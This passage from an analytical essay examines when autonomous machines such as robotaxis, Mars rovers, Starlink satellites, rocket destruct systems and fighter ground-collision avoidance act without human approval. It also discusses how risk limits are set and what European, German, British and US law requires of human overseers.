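Waymo's main evidence is its crash record. Waymo writes in its letter that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. PhillyVoice notes that several studies, including recent findings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, support the claim that driverless cars are safer, but that the research is still limited and not standardised.

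Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). There are now many more of the cars, so the increase that critics point to doesn't show that they have become more dangerous. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and in 82 of them the Waymo was stopped. The experts' objection that the cars have driven only in limited conditions is stronger. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in about six weeks, and the company has halted all freeway trips until it is confident that the cars can handle such closures.

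An average can also hide a particular weakness. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, puts the cars' rate of school bus violations at perhaps ten times the human rate, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. The estimate is hard to check, partly because the known violations come mainly from Austin, where school buses carry enforcement cameras. Even if Koopman is right, Waymo's cars could injure far fewer people overall than human drivers do. Koopman also warns that if the violations began with newer software, the miles driven with older versions are weak evidence of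 how the cars behave now.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistants are safe enough together. The crash record measures their combined safety, which is what a passenger needs to know, but it can't show what the assistants contribute. Suppose two fleets each have ten crashes in ten million miles. In the first, the assistants make no difference. In the second, the software alone would have had 30 crashes, but the assistants prevented 22 and caused two. If a power cut overloads the assistants, the second fleet has to stop or accept three times as many crashes.

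Much of what assistants do never appears in crash data. The Austin car broke the law because of an assistant's wrong answer but hit nothing. A car that blocks an ambulance while it waits for a reply has not crashed either. The Los Angeles figures for stopped cars do not separate those waiting at a red light from those waiting for an assistant, so they can't show whether slow answers lead to crashes.

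Companies could measure the assistants' contribution directly by having the software record what the car would have done without an answer to each request, then comparing that with what happened. To estimate how often assistants are wrong, a company could send a random sample of yes-or-no questions to two people who cannot see each other's replies. If they disagreed on 100 out of 20,000 questions, at least 100 of the 40,000 answers, or 0.25%, must be wrong. The true figure would be higher, because this method misses every question that both people got wrong.

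## Where do machines act without a person's approval, and with what results?

Machines now act without waiting for a person's approval in Mars exploration, fighter aircraft, rocket launches and satellite operations, and people do their part beforehand or afterwards. A robotaxi that needs advice can usually stop and wait for it, but a Mars rover would have to wait far longer, and there is no time to ask when a fighter aircraft is diving or a rocket has left its course. Satellite operators often have hours, but some of them have too many decisions to make.

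### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. Perseverance, which the JPL laboratory runs for NASA, drives at up to 4.2 cm a second. At that speed, if an operator on Earth saw a rock in a picture and immediately ordered the rover to stop, it would drive about 63 m between taking the picture and receiving the order.

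The rover therefore finds its own way round obstacles. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software builds a height map from stereo images and compares 1,694 possible paths, each about 6 m long. It ranks them by estimated cost and checks the most promising ones for safety. The rover drives only the first metre or so of the chosen path, then plans again.

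The safety check finds the highest and lowest ground on which each wheel might rest, according to Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*. From these heights it calculates the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the body. It rejects the path if any of them breaks a limit, however unlikely that case is, so it is not a chance constraint. Its accuracy depends on the height map. In a 130 m test with another rover, camera errors put the rover outside the calculated bounds in 1.26% of samples, until the researchers added a 15 mm margin to the heights.

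Perseverance's software does take probability into account for wheel slip. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, describes tables of expected slip on different slopes, calculated at chosen confidence levels. The tables determine how large an area the software has to check around each wheel.

People still choose where the Perseverance rover goes. In the spring of 2022, the mission team wanted to reach an ancient river delta quickly. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover covered 5,063 m in 24 drives over 31 Martian days, and that its software planned 94.8% of the distance. No earlier NASA rover had driven as far as 2 km in that time.

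The team had made the job easier by choosing a 4.8 km route around a field of rocks and sand ripples instead of a 2.4 km route through it. Planners set waypoints about 120 m apart and marked areas to avoid, because the software can detect the shape of the ground but not loose sand. At the start of each planning shift, an analyst reviewed the latest data and decided whether the rover could safely continue. Analysts decided against continuing only once, after a software fault had reset the rover's computer during a drive.

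Another drive ended because the planner found no acceptable path. The rover had to pass between two craters, but after 470 m its position was so uncertain that the safety margins around the craters left no room between them. The rover stopped, and people used new images to locate it. Stopping is usually safe on Mars, so the software can be cautious.

Cautious settings can still slow a rover down a lot. For two months in 2024, the ground was too steep and rocky for the software's settings, and people had to plan every drive. Those drives averaged 43 m, compared with 130 m for autonomous ones. The engineers ran thousands of simulations and raised the planner's tilt limit from 16° to 20°, and later to 24°. A separate check, which runs eight times a second, still stopped the rover if its actual tilt passed 25°.

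*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 42.3 km by December 2025, over 90% of it autonomously. That percentage slightly overstates the rover's autonomy, because it steered itself around hazards for only about 75% of the distance. For most of the rest of the 90%, it mapped the ground but followed a path that people had drawn.

That month Anthropic's AI model Claude also took over part of the planners' work. JPL gave it the orbital images and slope data that planners normally use, and it drew the route and placed the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own work. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to R&D World, they also made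 minor changes, partly because ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly.

The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later. Two successful drives are far too few to estimate how often such routes would fail. The rover still chose its own path between the waypoints, so a poor route was more likely to cause an early stop than an accident. Abcouwer and colleagues used machine learning in a similarly limited way. In their simulations, a neural network predicted which paths would fail the safety check so that the software could try better ones first, but paths still had to pass the check. As in run-time assurance, simpler software limits what the complex software can do.

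Perseverance has set the record for distance driven on another world, according to JPL. But people kept it away from much of the worst ground, so its driving history can't show how well the software would do without their help.

### Avoiding collisions in orbit

Many satellite operators have analysts on call around the clock to decide whether a computed collision probability is high enough to move a satellite, while SpaceX lets software decide using a threshold, according to *Collision avoidance* from the German space agency, DLR.

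In its July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says its Starlink satellites use a collision-risk threshold of 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000, as well as criteria based on distance. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, a rate of about 40 a year per satellite. At the usual threshold, the twelve NASA satellites in the study described earlier would have needed only three to five each over two years, though they were in different orbits and fewer objects were in space at the time.

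Starlink's satellites make a total of 47 manoeuvres an hour. If an analyst needed half an hour for each decision, SpaceX would need 24 analysts on duty at all times. NASA also notes that the time needed to plan manoeuvres limits how many satellites one person can manage.

SpaceX also argues that people would be too slow. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a close approach between a Starlink satellite and another satellite in late 2025. It looked harmless at first, with a predicted miss distance of about 9,000 m. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning, which cut the predicted distance to 60 m. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. The company says the response might have failed if a person had had to approve it, but an analyst who took ten minutes would still have left hours to spare. Faster tracking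 made the timely response possible in this case, and the number of decisions is a better argument for automation than the time a person needs to approve one.

It is much harder to tell how many collisions the manoeuvres prevented. If all 207,152 approaches had only just passed the threshold, the expected number of collisions without manoeuvres would have been 0.06. Some approaches were far more dangerous than that, but it is impossible to tell how many from the total number of approaches.

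The total number of manoeuvres can rise without orbits becoming more dangerous. SpaceX made 2,219 manoeuvres in six months when it used a threshold of 1 in 100,000, according to Space Intel Report. Its constellation has since grown, and a stricter threshold produces more manoeuvres even if the traffic stays the same.

*Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) quotes two experts who worry about the trend. One of them, Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham, says that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. On those figures, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. Lewis's estimate of the remaining risk seems too high, because one in a million is above SpaceX's threshold and would trigger another manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre left a risk of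 3 in 10 million instead, the chance would be 26%. That is still high, and it excludes the risk from approaches that never reached the threshold.

The other expert, Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, complains that satellites are "dodging ghosts", which burns fuel and shortens their lives. A low threshold causes needless manoeuvres, but it largely avoids probability dilution. In the earlier example with a combined radius of 10 m, a predicted direct hit would trigger a manoeuvre at a tracking uncertainty of up to 13 km, compared with 0.7 km at the usual threshold.

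No threshold can make up for bad data. SpaceX reports that some operators share no predicted orbits and that others share physically implausible ones or understate their uncertainty. Before the late-2025 manoeuvre, the computed probability of a collision was zero. Much of the work left for people is getting better information from other operators and agreeing on who will move. When another satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, its operator typically takes responsibility early on and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter, so that the two satellites don't both manoeuvre at once.

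### Destroying a rocket that leaves its course

For decades, a range safety officer on the ground watched each rocket's track and could destroy the rocket by radio if it threatened people below. A rocket travelling at 3 km/s covers 9 km in the three seconds a person might need to react. Many rockets now carry a computer that makes the decision. It works out the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and compares them with limits people loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the computer shuts down the engines or sets off explosive charges. SpaceX's Falcon 9 began to rely on such a system in 2017.

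On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, a computer correctly set off the destruct charges automatically after the rocket had lost control. The charges were too weak to destroy the rocket promptly, and it took about 40 seconds to break up.

In March 2024 the Japanese rocket Kairos destroyed itself and its satellite five seconds after lift-off. Its maker, Space One, later said the rocket had climbed slightly more slowly than predicted, which put it outside limits that had been set too narrowly. A human safety officer who saw a slow but straight climb might have waited, although officers can also wait too long.

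Successful launches show that these systems didn't destroy a working rocket. They provide little evidence of whether the systems would destroy one that went off course, because a rocket that stays on course never triggers them.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in F-16s, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In 2014 the Air Force began equipping F-16s with the automatic system that later saved the student pilot over Arizona. It detects an imminent crash by comparing the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The F-35 has had a version since 2019.

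Suppose a jet dives at 45° and 250 m/s. It loses about 180 m in the second it takes to roll upright and roughly another 470 m in a 5 g pull-up, so an automatic recovery system can wait until the jet is about 650 m above the ground. If the pilot had two seconds to approve the recovery, the system would have to request approval about 350 m higher. Pilots dive to 1,000 m on purpose, so it would often request approval unnecessarily, and an unconscious pilot would not answer. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision.

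Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. Popular Science describes two saves from 2020, when pilots passed out on separate flights over Nevada and the software took over, in one case at about 2,600 feet (800 m). These cases are much better evidence of benefit than Starlink's manoeuvres, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died.

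A count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up needlessly. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of deaths from crashes into the ground. Checking that figure would require knowing how many equipped aircraft have hit the ground anyway. The system protects only against terrain on its map, and the Air Force has developed a separate one to prevent collisions between aircraft.

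### What the successes have in common

| | Trigger | Automatic response | Cost of a needless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | No path passes the safety check | Stop | Driving time |
| Starlink satellite | Collision probability above 3 in 10 million | Change orbit slightly | A little fuel |
| Rocket | Flight outside preset limits | Shut down or destroy the rocket | The rocket and its cargo |
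| Fighter aircraft | Predicted path hits the ground | Roll upright and pull up | An interrupted manoeuvre |

Each system has a narrow task, and its response is triggered by a number it can measure or calculate. Engineers can test that response thousands of times, at least in simulation, before anyone depends on it. They also have to test the hardware that carries out the decision, as Starship's slow break-up shows.

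The last column helps to explain how cautious each system can be. SpaceX's threshold implies that a collision is more than three million times as bad as a manoeuvre, compared with ten thousand times for the industry standard, if we apply the earlier rule for requests for help, which weighs expected harm against the burden of acting. The higher ratio is defensible when a manoeuvre uses little fuel and debris from a collision could destroy other satellites. If a rocket's system responds needlessly, it destroys the rocket, so its limits have to leave room for normal variation, which the limits for Kairos did not.

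In several of the failures, the software followed its rule but had the wrong information, such as a poor prediction of a rocket's speed or of another satellite's path. A person asked for approval at the last moment would usually have seen the same wrong numbers. People had a better chance of finding such errors earlier, or after the event, as the rover's engineers did when they revised its tilt limits.

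City driving only partly meets these conditions. Emergency braking has a measurable trigger and a well-tested response, but the Waymo in Austin had no single measurement that showed whether the school bus was loading children. False alarms are also more disruptive in traffic, because a robotaxi that stops for every doubtful object blocks the street, while Starlink satellites can dodge a thousand times a day without disturbing anyone.

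## Who sets the acceptable risk, and when does the law require a person?

SpaceX chose the collision risk at which its satellites move out of the way, because the figure can't be derived from orbital mechanics. Risk limits in general have to be chosen. A planner can find the plan that minimizes its objective within a given limit, and an engineer can run it with several limits to see how the objective changes. In the simulated room with a narrow gap and a detour, tightening the limit from 10% to 1% tripled the objective. Whether the lower risk justifies that increase depends on the harm a collision would do and who would suffer it.

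Economists can extend the calculation by putting a money value on each death avoided. The US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million. At that value, a stricter limit that cuts a delivery van's chance of killing someone from one in a million trips to one in two million is worth up to $6.50 a trip. But the $13 million figure is itself a choice, and the result is the same whether the person killed would be the customer or a passer-by.

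### A number in the air, a careful driver on the road

Aviation regulators express acceptable risk as a number. For large airliners, US and European rules require any equipment failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of accidents due to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner has a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allocated the risk from systems equally among them.

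Manufacturers reach such figures through redundancy. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Redundancy helps much less with a planner that misjudges a pedestrian, because a second copy of the software would make the same mistake.

Road regulators mostly compare automated cars with human drivers. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If that driver could have avoided the crash, the car has to avoid it too. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful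 and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver because the average includes people who drive drunk.

The European Union's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles combine the two approaches by letting the manufacturer propose a target and giving one death per ten million hours of operation as a guide.

A careful-driver test can catch weaknesses that a limit on deaths per hour misses. A car that never recognises a child chasing a ball might still meet the limit, because such scenes are rare, but it would fail a test in which a careful driver would have stopped. The test is less likely to catch mistakes that no careful driver would make, such as repeatedly forgetting which way a pedestrian is walking, unless somebody thinks of them beforehand. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) wants regulators to test both ordinary driving and situations in which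 the usual rules conflict, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

### From an hourly rate to a planner's setting

An hourly risk target has to be converted into a limit on each plan before a planner can use it. Suppose a car replans every second and each plan covers ten one-second steps. In an hour, the car makes 3,600 plans and carries out only the first step of each. If each plan uses its whole risk allowance, spread evenly over the steps, the hourly risk is 360 times the limit on each plan. In the worst case described earlier, where every plan uses its whole allowance on the first step, it is 3,600 times the limit.

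The first row of the table uses the US death rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles and an average speed of 30 mph.

| Target | Deaths or catastrophic failures per hour | Limit per plan, risk spread evenly | Limit per plan, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drivers' record | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| EU guide figure for driverless vehicles | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.6 billion | 1 in 36 billion |
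| One catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 360 billion | 1 in 3.6 trillion |

A common limit in the experiments described earlier is a 1% chance of failure per plan. If that risk is spread evenly, a planner could fail 3.6 times an hour. The 1% limit is ten million times looser than the limit in the first row.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a planner usually counts merely coming too close to something as a failure. If only one such failure in a thousand killed anybody, the limit in the first row would be one in a million per plan, which is still ten thousand times stricter than 1%.

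Margins alone can't bring an autonomous system's risk down to that of US drivers. To match them, the system can take a risk of at most one in ten billion per step. If errors are Gaussian, this requires a margin of 6.4 standard deviations. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the margin grows to 100,000 standard deviations, and the warehouse cart would have to stay 10 km from the crate. Conformal prediction would need ten billion calibration trajectories for each step.

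The alternative is to measure the whole system on the road. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without killing anyone before its owner could be 95% confident that its death rate is below the US average. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would take a little over a year to drive that far, but the company changes the software in the meantime.

### Who bears the risk

US rules for rocket launches treat people differently depending on whether they chose the risk. Launches may cause at most one expected casualty among the public per 10,000 launches, and no launch may expose any member of the public to more than a one-in-a-million risk of becoming a casualty. The second limit stops an operator from meeting the first by concentrating the danger on a single farmhouse under the flight path. The rules set no numerical limit for passengers. The company must instead describe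 the dangers in writing, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and each passenger must give signed consent.

A robotaxi's passenger also chooses to get in, though probably without reading about the risks. The cyclist beside it has made no such choice and gains little from the trip. A single Δ for "collision" limits the sum of the two people's risks, so a planner could lower the passenger's risk by raising the cyclist's and stay within the limit. Separate limits, like those in the air-taxi example, would prevent this.

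The people who supervise a machine may not have meaningfully consented either. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a crisis of informed consent among users of driver-assistance systems, who are responsible for a car's behaviour without being trained or really understanding its limits. Names such as "Full Self-Driving" make the problem worse.

When individuals cannot consent to a risk, the public has to approve the limit on it instead, and people can only approve a limit they know about. Compensation helps, but it is not the same as consent. The law firm CMS writes in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* that a German company operating remotely driven vehicles is liable for accidents even when it is not at fault. An injured cyclist can therefore claim compensation without proving that the company made a mistake, but still had no say in the risk.

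### What European law asks of the overseer

Laws that require a person differ in what the person must be able to do.

| Rules | Person | What the person must be able to do | Constant watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer of a high-risk system | Understand, override and stop it | Depends on the risk |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Technical supervisor | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre, switch the vehicle off | No |
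| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Drive one vehicle | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver in the seat | Take over on request | No |
| Britain's 2024 Act | User-in-charge | Take over on request | No |

The most general rule is *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and override or disregard that output. The system must also have a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state", which is harder to provide for a car on a motorway than for a machine in a factory.

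The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the machine. But someone who is aware of it can still miss a failure after an hour of watching, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

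No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

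Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's provisions cover products that have certain safety laws of their own, such as cars and aircraft, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots and warehouse carts, into the same group, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. The Act excludes purely military systems altogether.

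### Germany's supervisor and its remote driver

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, if each has a technical supervisor. The role helps Germany comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The Library of Congress (2021) describes the supervisor as a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and activate manoeuvres. The vehicle's registered keeper has the duty of supervision but may delegate it.

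*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vehicle and its supervisor divide the work. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition and alert the supervisor. The supervisor then either approves a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggests another. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. After a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the supervisor must find out what caused it and whether it was necessary before the vehicle moves on. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

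Shi and colleagues classify this as remote assistance. They count a person as assisting if the vehicle uses the person's input in perception or planning, and as driving if the input goes straight to the steering or brakes. An assistant could have a steering wheel, as long as the software treated its movements only as advice.

They see a danger when an assistant sends the vehicle somewhere its software would not have gone. If the assistant declares a detected object harmless, the software may ignore it and no longer avoid it reliably. They therefore think the assistant has to keep watching until the vehicle is back in conditions it can handle, rather than answer a question and turn to the next car.

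Since 1 December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads, in a trial that ends on 30 November 2030. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) makes the remote person the legal driver. That person must

- work in Germany as an employee of the vehicle's keeper
- be at least 21 and have held the right licence for three years
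- complete training that covers delay, workload and handovers
- drive only one vehicle at a time.

The video and the commands together may take at most 0.2 seconds. If they take longer, the system has to calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would in 0.2 seconds:

v_new = v × 0.2/L

where L is the measured delay. At 50 km/h and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h. Few laws on supervision contain anything this measurable. The rule limits only the distance covered during the delay, though, and leaves the driver's own reaction time to training and regular checks.

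Bird & Bird's *Germany* points out that traffic law requires drivers to put up a warning triangle and wait at the scene of an accident, which a driver in a control centre can't do. The ordinance obliges the company to plan how it will comply with such rules, so the company could send a colleague. CMS adds that one person may watch several vehicles while driving only one. That may be lawful, but such a person could easily miss a hazard, as the ten-screen example showed.

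### Britain, the United Nations and the United States

Under Britain's 2024 Act, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", so a car that needs a person ready to brake is not legally self-driving. Some vehicles will have a user-in-charge, who may do other things but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. Others will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will have to deal with problems during the trip. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

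UN Regulation 157 also lets the driver look away, but the car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own. By the estimates given earlier, that is enough time for nearly any driver who responds at all. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that also covers vehicles without a driver.

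The United States had no federal performance standards for automated vehicles when Tsipursky wrote in November 2026, although the road safety regulator had said in July that it was speeding up work on them. California has required a two-way link between a driverless test car and a remote operator since 2018, and its newer rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Companies there have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an order. The police can send the company a notice when a car with nobody inside breaks a traffic law. Tsipursky wants regulators to go further and define what a remote helper may authorise, how the company records each authorisation and how quickly it can withdraw the helper's power to give one.

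The basic federal rule for small drones requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the aircraft and allows each pilot to fly only one at a time, unless the operator has a waiver. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. They would replace the traditional pilot with a flight coordinator, who oversees largely automated flights and intervenes if necessary, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company, which makes sense when drones fly themselves and the company decides how many each coordinator oversees.

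### Why require a person, and why not always

One reason to require a person is accountability. When a machine hurts somebody, the victim wants an explanation and someone who can be made to pay or change their conduct, and software can provide neither. A named person who can be held responsible also has a motive to refuse an unsafe trip. Another reason is that people can recognise situations nobody planned for. Anyone at the scene in Austin could see that the robotaxi was blocking an ambulance, which a limit on collisions does not cover. People who share the road with machines may also accept the risk more readily if they know a person can step in.

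None of these reasons requires a person to approve every action. A company can pay damages without employing a supervisor, and a person can help with an unforeseen situation only if they learn of it in time. Requiring approval can also cause harm, because an unconscious fighter pilot cannot approve the pull-up that would prevent a crash. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends full autonomy for low-risk tasks and a human decision for high-risk ones. But the level of risk alone is a poor guide to when a person should decide, because emergency braking can be life-or-death and leaves no time to ask.

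The most serious objection to a blanket rule is that the person may take the blame for harm they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which people blamed the users of partly automated cars even when they had little chance of preventing the crash. In the example of the human backstop, a typical driver with two seconds' warning removed less than a third of the risk. A law that made that driver fully responsible would let the manufacturer avoid responsibility for the risk the driver could not remove.

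After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver bore some blame, but Uber's decisions about braking and supervision affected every car in the fleet.

Mitchell and colleagues object that official guidance sets out what overseers must do but rarely addresses whether they can do it. One remedy is to base overseers' liability on what they are able to do. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proposal for a legal role called "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the car had given adequate warnings and information. Britain's Act similarly protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until the user has received a request to take over and had enough time to respond.

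### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to define what a person's involvement has to achieve. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. It entered UN talks on autonomous weapons the following year. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. They based these on a theory that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons.

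The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If a pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake, the car has to brake. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person, in design, deployment or operation, who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

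Neither condition requires a person in the loop. The system that pulls fighter jets out of dives meets both, because it responds to the approaching ground and the pilot's wish to survive, and the engineers and commanders behind it know what it does. An operator's presence satisfies neither condition if the operator approves a hundred requests an hour without reading them. The idea's main strength is that it directs attention to the system's behaviour rather than the supervisor's job title.

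Applying the conditions is harder. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. When Uber's software held back the brakes, it was responding to a reason, avoiding needless hard stops, but not to the reason that mattered most to the pedestrian. Both conditions are matters of degree. A car that brakes for 99.9% of pedestrians tracks the reason to brake fairly well, but the theory has no threshold for deciding whether that is enough. A company could also try to satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a manager who has never seen the software's test results. With neural networks, even the engineers may be unable to predict a particular decision, although they can measure how often such decisions are wrong.

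Liu and Xu acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. They report that the United States considers it too subjective and ambiguous. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive 3000.09 instead requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require approval for each target, but it does require realistic testing, trained operators and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but the reviews at least require named officials to decide what it means for a particular weapon.
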